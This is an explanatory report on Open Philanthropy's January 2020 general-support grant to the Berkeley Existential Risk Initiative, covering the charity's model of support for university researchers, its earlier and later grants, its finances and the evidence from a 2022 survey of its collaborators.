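# Open Philanthropy's general-support grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, January 2020

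## How BERI supports university researchers

In January 2020 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $150,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small charity that gives practical help to university researchers. The grant was for general support, so BERI could spend it on any part of its work, and Open Philanthropy intended it to help BERI establish new collaborations. The date comes from *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2020), an entry in the grant list of Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

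An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers in this field study pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Most of the groups BERI helps study advanced AI. Many researchers in the field work at universities, and BERI exists to handle practical chores for them. When BERI has an ongoing arrangement to help a particular group or academic, it calls this a "collaboration".

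Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. On his website, he describes its purpose as helping research groups streamline their operations. Critch also worked as a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a UC Berkeley group that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control and in line with human values. CHAI became BERI's first main collaborator.

Critch first asked for $50,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for donors in the effective altruism movement, gave all it had, $14,838, and other donors made up the rest. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout report, its manager argued that the new charity, being independent of any university, could help several groups and move faster than a university. The manager knew Critch and trusted him to make it work, but had not looked closely at whether someone else would have funded the charity.

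### Why university groups wanted outside help

Open Philanthropy's page for an earlier grant, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), reports the funder's "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. The page gives no figures for this.

The best-documented example is the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on existential risk that ran from 2005 to 2024 inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, the institute's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could start using it. The institute also left a large part of a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and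 later froze hiring. Sandberg worked at the institute and warns that his history is not unbiased. Relations between the institute and the faculty were unusually bad by the end, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

UC Berkeley requires a written justification from any department that wants to skip competitive bidding on a federally funded purchase of $10,000 or more, or on any other purchase of $100,000 or more. A few days of event planning would probably cost less than either sum, so delays on small jobs more likely come from the number of people who have to act first. At the University of California's Office of the President, a department that wants a new contractor must consult specialists to make sure that existing staff could not do the work, then send a request form to the department head, with more steps after that. The Berkeley campus has its own procedures. Waiting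 times also vary widely with the kind of purchase. The University of Central Missouri's *Procurement Quick Reference Guide* (2019) lists estimates from 0–2 days for one kind to 45–180 days for another.

BERI saw a second problem besides bureaucracy. In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, it pointed out that young academics advance by writing papers. Cleaning up a software package for others to use does little for a doctoral student's career, even if the whole field would benefit. A contractor who hopes to work in industry, where employers value finished products, has good reason to want that job.

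### From request to hire

According to the proposal, a researcher first comes to BERI with a known gap, such as a conference that nobody is free to run, and they discuss whether BERI could fill it. BERI's executive director then consults the charity's advisors and vets the task for its "impact and replaceability". BERI did not define these terms, but effective altruists use them fairly consistently. Impact is how much good the task would do, here by advancing work on existential risk. Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would do the task if BERI declined, and a high likelihood counts against the task.

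When a researcher needed to hire someone, BERI's standard policy was to give the new employee or contractor small projects, typically for two months, before offering work that required much training or much of a researcher's attention. BERI expected to try a few people for some roles and budgeted several trial periods for each of those roles. It considered this freedom to try people out one of its main advantages over university groups. A short, urgent job could presumably serve as a trial.

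After a successful trial, BERI offers the contractor a longer engagement. BERI handles hiring, onboarding and payroll, and covers the cost from donations it has raised, so the researcher pays nothing. In a 2023 call for applicants, BERI described its support as free and listed equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and expert help as common examples. Both university research groups and individual academics could apply.

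BERI wanted to hire a machine learning engineer for CHAI to reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. An event coordinator, a Python developer, an illustrator and a typesetter for papers were lower priorities. It also wanted a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks. BERI planned to move money freely within a collaboration's budget towards whichever roles proved most valuable.

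### Two early cases, and some later ones

CHAI held its first annual workshop on Friday 5 and Saturday 6 May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI was arranging the event at short notice and partly outside office hours, and Berkeley's staff were not available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who assisted the CHAI professor Stuart Russell, wrote afterwards that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone was part of the administration whose gaps BERI was filling, and she wanted this kind of help to continue through an ongoing partner who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies. The workshop is a strong case of BERI providing help that would have been hard to replace, since the date was fixed and the usual staff were unavailable.

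The other case concerns CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built the site and maintained it herself. BERI lent CHAI a web developer it already had under contract. Milli or a colleague would email him a request, and he usually handled it the same day, faster than she had managed. She said this left her more attention for AI research, which included *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a paper she and three co-authors posted in May 2017. BERI's help made less difference in this case because CHAI was already trying to hire its own web contractor through the university, and BERI's developer filled in in the meantime.

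Both testimonials come from a funding application, and BERI chose which to include. They are decent evidence that the service could work as described, but little evidence of how often it did. BERI had also completed only a few projects by mid-2017.

Later examples are more varied. Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), mentioned hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying for monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors in other countries, and buying from a supplier that the researcher's university does not support. Only the first is mainly about speed. A researcher who needs an unsupported supplier may not be able to buy from it through the university at all.

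Bernath also argued that the help improves morale because it unblocks projects that people care about. BERI had made a similar argument in 2017, when it hoped that some researchers would stop feeling like typical academics and start to feel that someone believed in their work. This seems plausible, but neither text gives measurements to support it. By 2026 BERI had expanded its services to include fiscally sponsored projects, for which it handles money, staff and compliance outside the university collaborations.

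### Where the model can fail

BERI responds to researchers' requests, and in 2017 it told Open Philanthropy that this made its results hard to predict. A funder could not hold it to a list of planned outputs, because nobody knew what researchers would ask for. This approach also means that a group that has never heard of BERI, or does not think to ask, gets no help, even if it needs help more than the groups that do ask.

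BERI found it difficult to recruit contractors when it could not promise them funds for at least a year of work, and it was reluctant to commit its own staff to projects it might not have the money to finish.

BERI expected the people it helped to end up satisfied, and it proposed to treat their satisfaction as a useful proxy for success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". The proxy depends heavily on that choice, because a researcher's satisfaction may show that the web developer was quick without showing that the researcher's own project makes human extinction less likely. A group whose work achieved nothing could still be delighted with BERI's help. People are also easier to satisfy when a service is free.

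Besides satisfaction, BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked, and perhaps estimates of the researchers' hours it had saved. The reasons for refusal would be the most informative, since they would show whether the replaceability check ever led BERI to turn down a request. But BERI meant to share these records only with funders, in confidence. It came closer to a public test in January 2022, with an anonymous survey that asked collaborators what would have happened without its help.

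The vetting was not fully independent either. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* identifies Critch as BERI's executive director in its early period, so he judged requests. He had helped to launch CHAI and became its first research scientist in March 2018. His closeness to CHAI presumably helped BERI learn what CHAI needed, but it also meant that someone with a stake in CHAI was the main check on whether its requests deserved charitable money.

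### What university rules protect

One could object that slow procedures serve a purpose. The University of California (2021) bases its purchasing policy on the state's Public Contract Code, which requires it to seek competitive bids. Berkeley forbids departments to split orders to avoid competition and has them document exemptions for federal and state auditors. The US government's audit office explains in *Federal Research Grants* (GAO, 2016) that federal grant rules serve to prevent waste, fraud and abuse. Quick hiring also raises a question of fairness, because a charity that finds a research assistant in two days has hardly had time to advertise the job and will tend to pick from people it already knows. BERI hoped to build a network of contractors to draw on.

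The BERI funders named on the EA Forum are private, so the case for public bidding is weaker than it would be for taxpayers' money. BERI's transparency page has annual reports and audited accounts for 2020 to 2023 (for 2019 the accountants did a review, which is less thorough than an audit). BERI also prohibits discrimination and lets people complain anonymously through a professional mediator. These controls go a fair way towards answering the worry about misuse of money, but they do less for fair hiring, because accounts do not show who never heard about a job.

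Rules can also work against their own purpose. GAO found that requirements such as collecting several quotations for small purchases limit universities' ability to focus oversight on the areas at greatest risk of misuse. Formal hiring rules don't guarantee fairness either. Sandberg reports that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds in practice kept his institute from hiring some people from under-represented groups, though this is the institute's own account of its dispute with Oxford.

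General complaints about research bureaucracy only slightly strengthen the case for BERI. Nichols, Pritt and Helman (2025), in *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*, say researchers spend 44% of their research time on administrative tasks, though they accept that regulation is critical for accountability and safety. Much of that work must be reporting and compliance that no outside charity can do for researchers. A charity like BERI also could not have lifted Oxford's hiring freeze or renewed the contracts of the institute's staff.

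Working around an administration can also sour relations with it. Sandberg says one of his institute's failures was putting too little effort into university politics to keep a stable relationship with its faculty. The faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts before the institute closed in April 2024. Kone's testimonial suggests a safer approach. She wanted BERI to learn how Berkeley worked and to cover the hours and tasks that the university's staff could not.

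## What the grant was and how it differed from earlier ones

In January 2020, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 in general support, which it describes as "intended to help BERI establish new collaborations". It counts the grant towards its work on potential risks from advanced AI, and describes BERI as working with other "longtermist" organisations, including CHAI. (Longtermists think that protecting the long-run future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time.) Open Philanthropy has published little else about the grant. Claire Zabel investigated it for Open Philanthropy. Someone else wrote the published description, but she and BERI's staff reviewed it before publication.

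Open Philanthropy stated an aim for this general-support grant, but its description presents that aim as a hope, not a condition. In US charity accounting, a gift counts as restricted only if the donor limits it to something narrower than the charity's general purposes. A charity that spends a restricted grant on something other than its named purpose breaks the terms and may have to repay the money. Open Philanthropy's description includes no such limit, so BERI could apparently have spent all $150,000 on payroll software or on another engineer for CHAI.

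BERI had a practical reason to respect the aim. Open Philanthropy had funded it repeatedly, and a charity that ignores a regular funder's hopes may find the next grant harder to get. The grant agreement, which is not part of the public description, may also have included reporting duties.

Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget for the grant, a period for spending it, or a forecast of how many collaborations would follow. It also did not name any university groups that BERI had in mind, explain why it chose $150,000, or say whether BERI had asked for more. We can't infer much from these omissions, because Open Philanthropy also gave no reasons for a $705,000 grant to BERI two months earlier.

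### Dating the grant

Good Ventures dates the grant to January 2020, and Open Philanthropy confirms this in its description of a later general-support grant, which mentions "our January 2020 support". People who place the grant in 2019 may have been misled by the phrase "our January 2019 support" in the 2020 grant's original description. That phrase refers to an earlier grant for CHAI's engineers.

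Dating these grants from BERI's accounts could also easily put them a year out, because a charity may record money in a different year from the award. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes US charities' tax filings, lists BERI's total revenue for 2019 as $860,570. Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $955,000 that year in two grants, so BERI evidently recorded at least $94,000 of it in some other year.

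### The grants before it

The January 2020 grant was the fourth in a series that began in 2017.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and its work with CHAI | Daniel Dewey |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers for CHAI | Daniel Dewey |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | Machine learning researchers and continued work with CHAI | Daniel Dewey |
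| January 2020 | $150,000 | General support | Claire Zabel |

In its proposal for the first grant, BERI estimated that it needed $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI, both over 18 months. Open Philanthropy gave exactly the total, $403,890. It did not fund a larger option that BERI had also offered, which included another $245,810 for contractors to do extra work for CHAI or for other researchers BERI knew. At the time, Open Philanthropy saw BERI as valuable "insofar as it can provide CHAI with these types of services", though it thought BERI might plausibly help other academic institutions later.

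The next two grants also supported CHAI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy paid for engineers dedicated to the CHAI collaboration, whom BERI could hire temporarily or permanently. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI would make more progress with more engineering help. According to Open Philanthropy, the third grant covered one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI. Its date comes from Open Philanthropy's description of a later grant for CHAI's computing, which refers to "our November 2019 support".

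By the end of 2019, Open Philanthropy had awarded BERI $1,358,890. All of it was for direct work for CHAI except $162,490, about 12% of the total, for core operations, and the core staff spent part of their time managing the CHAI work. The January 2020 grant was the first that BERI could use without any tie to CHAI. It was also the smallest of the four, at about a tenth of their combined value.

Open Philanthropy probably made no grant to BERI in 2018. Its description of the November 2019 grant mentions only two earlier ones, from July 2017 and January 2019, and Good Ventures links to the same two. Timelines Wiki, which covers BERI's history up to April 2018, lists only the July 2017 grant. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because Open Philanthropy does not always mention every earlier grant. For example, its description of the January 2020 grant omits the one from November 2019.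 Both known grants from 2019 were for CHAI rather than general support, and there is no sign of a third that year.

The new grant was small by the funder's standards too. Good Ventures lists a February 2020 grant of $6,243,750 in general support to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does research on AI safety. That is about 42 times the $150,000 BERI received. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, received $375,000 in the same month. A January grant to the RAND Corporation for research on AI assurance was smaller than BERI's, at $30,751. A funder whose grants vary this much in size has little reason to write at length about one of $150,000.

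The change of investigator is harder to interpret. Dewey had handled three grants that depended mainly on whether CHAI needed help, while Zabel handled one that depended more on BERI itself. The change might reflect a different view of BERI inside Open Philanthropy, or just who had time.

### What general support can pay for

A restricted grant for CHAI pays for CHAI's engineers, but not for BERI to find its next collaborator. To take on a new group, BERI has to vet it, find out what its university allows, and set up contracts for a few trial jobs. Donors have little reason to fund this work for a particular group before BERI's help has proved useful to it, but unrestricted money can cover it.

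The work falls mostly on core staff, and in 2017 BERI had only a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager and a part-time IT consultant, plus some contractors. Critch, the director, wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. The core budget was meant to pay for a part-time deputy director, a replacement operations manager, and a contractor to write and edit. The operations manager would handle payroll, legal compliance and donations, work BERI needs done however many groups it supports. BERI wanted to be able to promise its staff one to two years of pay.

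A restricted grant can include some of these costs, as the 2017 grant did. It can also free a charity's unrestricted donations for other uses. If BERI had been paying for CHAI's web developer out of unrestricted donations, a new CHAI grant would have let it spend those donations on something else. But this only works if the charity has unrestricted donations, and in mid-2017 BERI had about $30,000 of them on hand.

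BERI has at times held a lot of money but had little to spend on itself. In December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $5 million to BERI's grantmaking programme. BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each that month. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $5.4 million of its $6.1 million in net assets, leaving about $700,000 that BERI could use as it chose.

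Because the January 2020 grant was for general support, Open Philanthropy had to trust BERI to choose good groups, and it gave up most of its ability to trace the money. When it paid for engineers at CHAI, which it had helped to launch, it could rely on its own view of CHAI's work and check fairly easily whether BERI had hired them. If BERI started a new collaboration after the 2020 grant, the grant might have paid for it, or it might have covered the rent while another donation paid for the collaboration. I think the trade was reasonable for a grant of this size, since restricting the money to new groups would have meant choosing them before BERI had found them.

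### How long $150,000 might last

The 2017 budget allotted $162,490 to core operations for 18 months, or about $9,000 a month. At that rate, $150,000 would last between 16 and 17 months, though BERI may have spent the money quite differently and its costs had probably risen by 2020.

Core staff alone also can't do much for a new group, which will want engineers, event coordinators or other contractors. BERI's unfunded 2017 option priced additional contractor work at $245,810 over 18 months. Adding core operations brings the total to about $22,700 a month, and at that rate the $150,000 grant would last less than seven months. So the grant could plausibly have kept a small office running for over a year while BERI looked for new collaborators, but BERI would have needed other donors to pay for much work for them over the same period.

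BERI's actual core costs for 2019 and 2020 are harder to establish. Its total expenses were $3,505,219 in 2019 and $2,804,516 in 2020, but these totals combine the costs of running BERI with engineers' pay and grants to other organisations. BERI's *Transparency* page has no 2019 annual report that might separate them. The $150,000 equalled about 16 days of BERI's total 2019 spending, but it would have covered core costs for longer, because they were only part of that total.

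The tax filing for 2023 does separate out management costs. Excluding $389,745 in grant money that BERI returned, they came to about $353,000, or $29,000 a month. At that rate, $150,000 would last about five months. The rate is probably too high for 2020, because BERI was much larger by 2023, with total expenses of almost $7 million. The categories also differ somewhat from those in the 2017 budget. Five to 17 months of core costs seems a fair guess for what the grant could cover.

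### BERI's finances when the grant arrived

In 2019, BERI was giving up a large part of its work. Besides helping university groups, it had been distributing Tallinn's donations to other charities. Griffes (2019), in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, shared BERI's announcement on 27 August that it planned to pass this role to one or more separate teams. Critch would oversee the change and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI would still make grants to individuals as part of its collaborations.

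Much of the role went to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's programme of grants to organisations. Tallinn had donated that money to BERI. The fund's first advisers were BERI board members, so the handover separated the two activities without putting different people in charge.

BERI made $1,615,933 in grants from December 2018 to November 2019, its last year in this role. Most of the money went to large organisations working on existential risk, including $600,000 to MIRI. Together, these grants and the new fund's $2 million exceed BERI's total 2019 expenses of $3.5 million, so some of this money must belong to another year or to accounts outside BERI's own. Subtracting both from the total therefore doesn't show what BERI spent on its own work.

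The handover may help explain why the grant was for new collaborations. Once BERI no longer chose charities for Tallinn, its main work was supporting university groups, and that work had so far depended heavily on CHAI. Its staff may also have had more time to look for other groups. But Open Philanthropy did not mention the handover when it described the grant, and BERI might have wanted to expand anyway, since it was already discussing small projects with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017.

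It is less clear how badly BERI needed the money. It ended 2019 with net assets of $2,857,038, about 19 times the size of the grant. This was down from $5,438,664 a year earlier, but the fall is weak evidence of financial trouble, because a charity paying out a large donation from a previous year will spend more than it receives. It would be more useful to know how much of the remaining $2.9 million BERI could spend on its own staff, which the total does not show.

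In December 2019, a month before the award, BERI was not seeking donations from the public, although it still had a page for people who wanted to give. This is some evidence that it was not desperate for cash, since a charity about to miss payroll would probably ask anyone for help. But BERI may still have wanted more money. It may have had enough for its existing collaborations but not enough to start others. Small donations take time to raise and are hard to predict, so a charity with a few large backers may sensibly prefer to ask them instead, and BERI may already have been discussing the new grant with Open Philanthropy.

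Tallinn was another possible source of funding. He had given BERI far more than Open Philanthropy had, and he remained interested in funding work on existential risk after the handover. If Open Philanthropy had refused, he or the new fund might have supplied some or all of the $150,000. The grant would then have made less difference than its size suggests, although without it BERI would have had to spend time asking and might have started its new collaborations later.

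## What BERI did next and what the evidence shows

On 6 May 2020, about four months after the grant, BERI posted *BERI seeking new collaborators* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It invited research groups and individual researchers to apply for free help, explaining that it was expanding its services to "a wider set of university-affiliated groups and projects". It also offered to help people try new ways of getting things done during the COVID-19 pandemic. The call fits the aim Open Philanthropy stated in January, and it is the earliest such call among the posts listed in the EA Forum's entry on BERI.

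By then BERI had provided over $1 million of administrative and operational support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. An old version of the EA Forum's entry names one group at each university: CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. So BERI had already supported groups other than CHAI when it posted the call, and probably before the grant too.

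Critch also announced changes to BERI's board and staff in February 2020, and Sawyer Bernath, who had joined in about mid-2019, took over as leader that year. If Bernath had more time for the job than Critch's one day a week, he might have looked for new groups even without Open Philanthropy's $150,000.

### Growth up to 2023

BERI repeated the call in each of the next three years and updated its running total of support each time.

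| Call | Support since 2017 | Universities named |
|---|---|---|
| BERI, 6 May 2020 | Over $1 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
| BERI, 29 April 2021 | Over $2 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge "and elsewhere" |
| BERI, 17 May 2022 | Over $4 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and elsewhere" |
| BERI, 14 July 2023 | Over $6 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and more" |

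These totals are too rough to give reliable yearly figures. "Over $1 million" could mean $1.1 million or $1.9 million, so the increase between the first two calls could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost $2 million. But if the first total was below $2 million, BERI provided at least $4 million in support in roughly the three years after the first call, at least twice as much as in the three years before it.

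BERI added new groups as its spending grew. Stanford and MIT appear by name for the first time in 2022, and both had collaborations that attracted their own donors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran summer research fellowships for which BERI received money in 2021. At MIT, BERI supported Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group, which Open Philanthropy funded as part of its work on biosecurity and pandemics.

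BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022. In July, *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022) put the number of research groups at 22. Applications under that year's call had closed only three weeks earlier, so most of the difference probably came from groups that joined another way or from a different counting method. The 2023 call was for "trial collaborators", presumably because BERI wanted to see how a group used its help before making a longer commitment.

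BERI expanded with a very small core staff. Bernath wrote that the deputy director would be BERI's first "core" hire since he was hired three years earlier. Everyone else it had hired in that time worked within a particular research group and did not help run the charity. If the January 2020 grant paid for more core work, it did so mainly through existing staff or outside services, because BERI added no one to the core team.

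### The January 2022 survey

The best evidence on whether BERI's help made a difference comes from an anonymous survey of its collaborators. BERI sent the survey in January 2022 to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. BERI had helped 47 of them in 2021, and it chose the other 11 because they had worked with it especially closely before then. Twenty-eight people (48%) answered.

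BERI asked them to estimate what share of the projects it had helped them with would probably not have happened without it. The average answer was 35%. They estimated that another 54%, on average, would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time or effort. The remaining 11% or so would presumably have gone just as well without BERI.

Only 23 people answered a separate question about what share of projects BERI had made slower or more difficult. Twenty-two said none and one said 20%, so the average was 1%.

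The 35% could be wrong by a lot, but if these answers are roughly right, BERI's help was often hard to replace. A third is a high share for a service that is largely hiring, purchasing and paperwork. The survey is also better evidence than the testimonials BERI sent to Open Philanthropy in 2017, because it covered every collaboration and people could complain anonymously.

One reason is that BERI averaged people's answers without weighting them by the number of projects each person had. Suppose one researcher had a single project, which needed BERI, and another had 20 projects, of which two needed BERI. Their answers of 100% and 10% would average 55%, although only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, needed BERI. An unweighted average could also be too low. BERI acknowledged that its averages falsely assumed each collaborator had the same number of projects.

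The 30 people who did not answer could change the result even more. If they had all answered 0%, the average would have been about 17% instead of 35%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would have been about 69%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had found BERI very useful probably had more reason to reply, so the true average may well be somewhat lower than 35%.

The respondents also had a reason to answer favorably, because they were receiving free help and could expect good results to make it easier for BERI to raise money and continue. Anonymity removes the fear of offending BERI but not this incentive. Even an honest researcher may find it hard to judge whether a project would have gone ahead without BERI, because that means guessing how the university would have responded or whether another charity would have helped.

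Even with an exact figure, a funder could not tell how much good BERI did. BERI did not define "project" in the questions, so someone might have counted a large conference and a software subscription equally. It also did not ask how long the delayed projects would have taken, how many hours its help had saved, or how much the projects mattered for existential risk. A researcher who had to drop one project would have spent the time on something else, which might have been almost as useful.

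### What collaborators liked and disliked

Most of the comments BERI published were positive. Ten people described what they liked, and several praised its speed and how little administrative work it required of them. One person doubted that they could have set up their organisation, or done some of the work on a particular project, without BERI, and called its help "pretty essential". BERI removed the names of the organisation and the project to protect the person's anonymity, so the account cannot be checked.

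Only four comments appeared under the question about dislikes, and two were not complaints. One person wished there were more of BERI, and another couldn't think of anything. A third found BERI's advice "generally 90% good" but thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. BERI left out this person's example, so it is hard to tell how serious the bad advice was.

The remaining complaint came from someone whose work no longer qualified for BERI's operational support after they left an organisation, so they had to move it to a different provider. They would have liked BERI to keep helping, at least for longer. Organising support around university groups means a researcher can lose it by changing jobs, even if the work continues and is just as valuable. BERI's later move into fiscal sponsorship could fill part of this gap.

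Several of the favourable comments were about an individual contact at BERI. Because the core team was so small, they may all have been about the same person, possibly Bernath. If so, the survey partly measured how well one employee answered emails, and BERI could not count on the same results if that employee left. By 2026 it had a different executive director, Elizabeth Cooper.

Elizabeth Cooper, who had earlier been deputy director, wrote in *BERI is Hiring* (2024) that BERI had "numerous examples" of projects that would not have happened without it. This agrees with the survey, but it comes from a job advertisement and gives no numbers. Cooper also reported that over the previous year she had spent 35% of her time directly supporting university collaborations, 23% on general management and 15% on finance. Money for BERI's core staff therefore pays for a good deal of work that collaborators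 never see.

### Did the grant cause the growth?

Open Philanthropy gave BERI money to establish new collaborations, BERI asked for applicants a few months later, and within two years it had more collaborations. This is consistent with the grant having worked, but BERI had other reasons to grow at the same time, since it had just handed over Tallinn's grantmaking and had a new leader.

BERI also had much more money from other sources. According to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, Tallinn had given it over $7 million by July 2022, Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and other funders about $5 million in total. BERI had also received $100,000 from the Future Fund, which was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it later returned all its FTX money. The January 2020 grant was under 5% of what Open Philanthropy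 had given and about 1% of BERI's funding from all sources. Bernath added the figures for Tallinn and the other funders in July 2022, according to the entry's edit history, so they are probably BERI's own count.

Some of the money in these totals was not available for new groups. Tallinn's $7 million may include the roughly $5 million he gave in 2017 for BERI to pass on to other charities, and Open Philanthropy had earmarked most of its earlier money for CHAI. Even without Tallinn's $5 million, the grant would be little more than 1% of the total.

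New collaborations also brought in their own funding. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, an entry in an online database of grants, records $333,000 from Tallinn in 2021 for BERI's work with SERI, more than twice the January 2020 grant. For 2020, Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles data from tax filings, lists $20,000 from the charity Founders Pledge for BERI's work with the Cambridge centre. It also lists $750,200 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation manages money for many donors, so some of the $750,200 could have come from Open Philanthropy.

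The grant may still have mattered more than its share of the total suggests, because it arrived early and could pay for anything. Tallinn's $333,000 could pay for the SERI collaboration once BERI had agreed to it, but the January 2020 grant could have paid for the staff time needed to set it up. Testing this would require BERI's 2020 budget for unrestricted money, or an account from Bernath of what he would have cut without the grant.

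The survey also can't show what would have happened to BERI without the $150,000, because respondents estimated only what would have happened to their projects without BERI. If BERI would have found the money elsewhere, the grant made little difference to those projects, however much they depended on BERI.

### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund BERI, mostly through grants for specific projects. The largest of these grants was $1,126,160, over seven times the January 2020 grant. It was for BERI to help set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator to help manage them.

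Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for the SERI fellowships in 2021. Good Ventures dates that grant to May, while Longterm Wiki dates it to March. Claire Zabel investigated it, as she had the January 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy gave another $400,000 for the fellowships in June 2022. Good Ventures also lists a $300,000 grant in July 2021 for work on AI safety standards.

Several smaller grants also went to particular researchers or events:

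- Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for Esvelt's group at MIT, after an earlier grant in November 2021.
- A competition to build AI systems that learn from human feedback in the video game Minecraft received $70,000 in July 2021, according to Longterm Wiki.
- Open Philanthropy gave $59,400 for the InterACT Laboratory.
- Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, led a project on aligning language models for which Longterm Wiki lists $40,000 over three years from June 2022.

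Together, these eight grants come to about $2.3 million. Open Philanthropy gave BERI only $170,000 in two later grants for general support or for its collaboration programme as a whole. One was $100,000 in general support, made after January 2020. The other was $70,000 for the university collaboration programme, which Longterm Wiki dates to October 2023. Open Philanthropy wanted BERI to use the $70,000 to enlarge its 2024 cohort, the group of applicants accepted for that year.

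The 2023 grant had much the same aim as the January 2020 grant, but it funded a specific programme. By then BERI had a regular intake, so Open Philanthropy could pay for more places without knowing which groups would fill them.

These grants are weak evidence that the January 2020 grant succeeded, because most of them depended on what Open Philanthropy thought of CHAI, SERI or Bowman's research. Still, a funder that comes back is probably at least somewhat satisfied, and sending over $1 million for a computer cluster through BERI suggests that Open Philanthropy trusted it to handle money and hire people. The $100,000 and $70,000 grants are better evidence that it valued BERI's broader work, but both were smaller than the original grant, and Open Philanthropy did not say in describing either of them how many collaborations the earlier money had produced.

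### BERI in 2026

BERI is now much larger. BERI reports on its 2026 home page that it has supported over 150 groups and projects since 2017, with more than $33 million in programme spending and over 550 researchers, staff, contractors and grantees. The spending figure is plausible, since BERI's total expenses for 2019, 2020 and 2023 alone were about $13 million. The number of groups is less certain, because BERI gives it as over 105 or over 115 elsewhere on the same page.

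In a 2026 hiring post, BERI counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants in 2025. These totals appear to include projects outside universities, such as policy initiatives and fellowship programmes, which BERI now also sponsors. The increase from 14 collaborations in 2022 therefore doesn't show that its university programme grew eightfold. The $33 million in programme spending also isn't directly comparable with the $6 million from the 2023 call, which covered administrative and operational support, because programme spending probably also includes grants that BERI made to other organisations.

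The core team remains small. BERI is looking for a deputy director who could run the charity within one to two years, and it expects to hire several more people over the next 12 months.

It is unclear whether BERI's help is still free. BERI described it as free in the 2023 call, but a later version of its website offers university groups "services and support" without calling them free. The change may only be stylistic, and the site lists no fees. Charities that sponsor outside projects commonly keep a percentage of the money they handle, so BERI may charge those projects and still help university groups for free.

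One of BERI's current vacancies suggests that even university groups may need to raise money for larger requests. BERI is hiring an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, for 10 hours a week at $35–50 an hour. Wages would total roughly $9,000 to $13,000 over the first six months, and BERI expects to extend the job only if fundraising succeeds.
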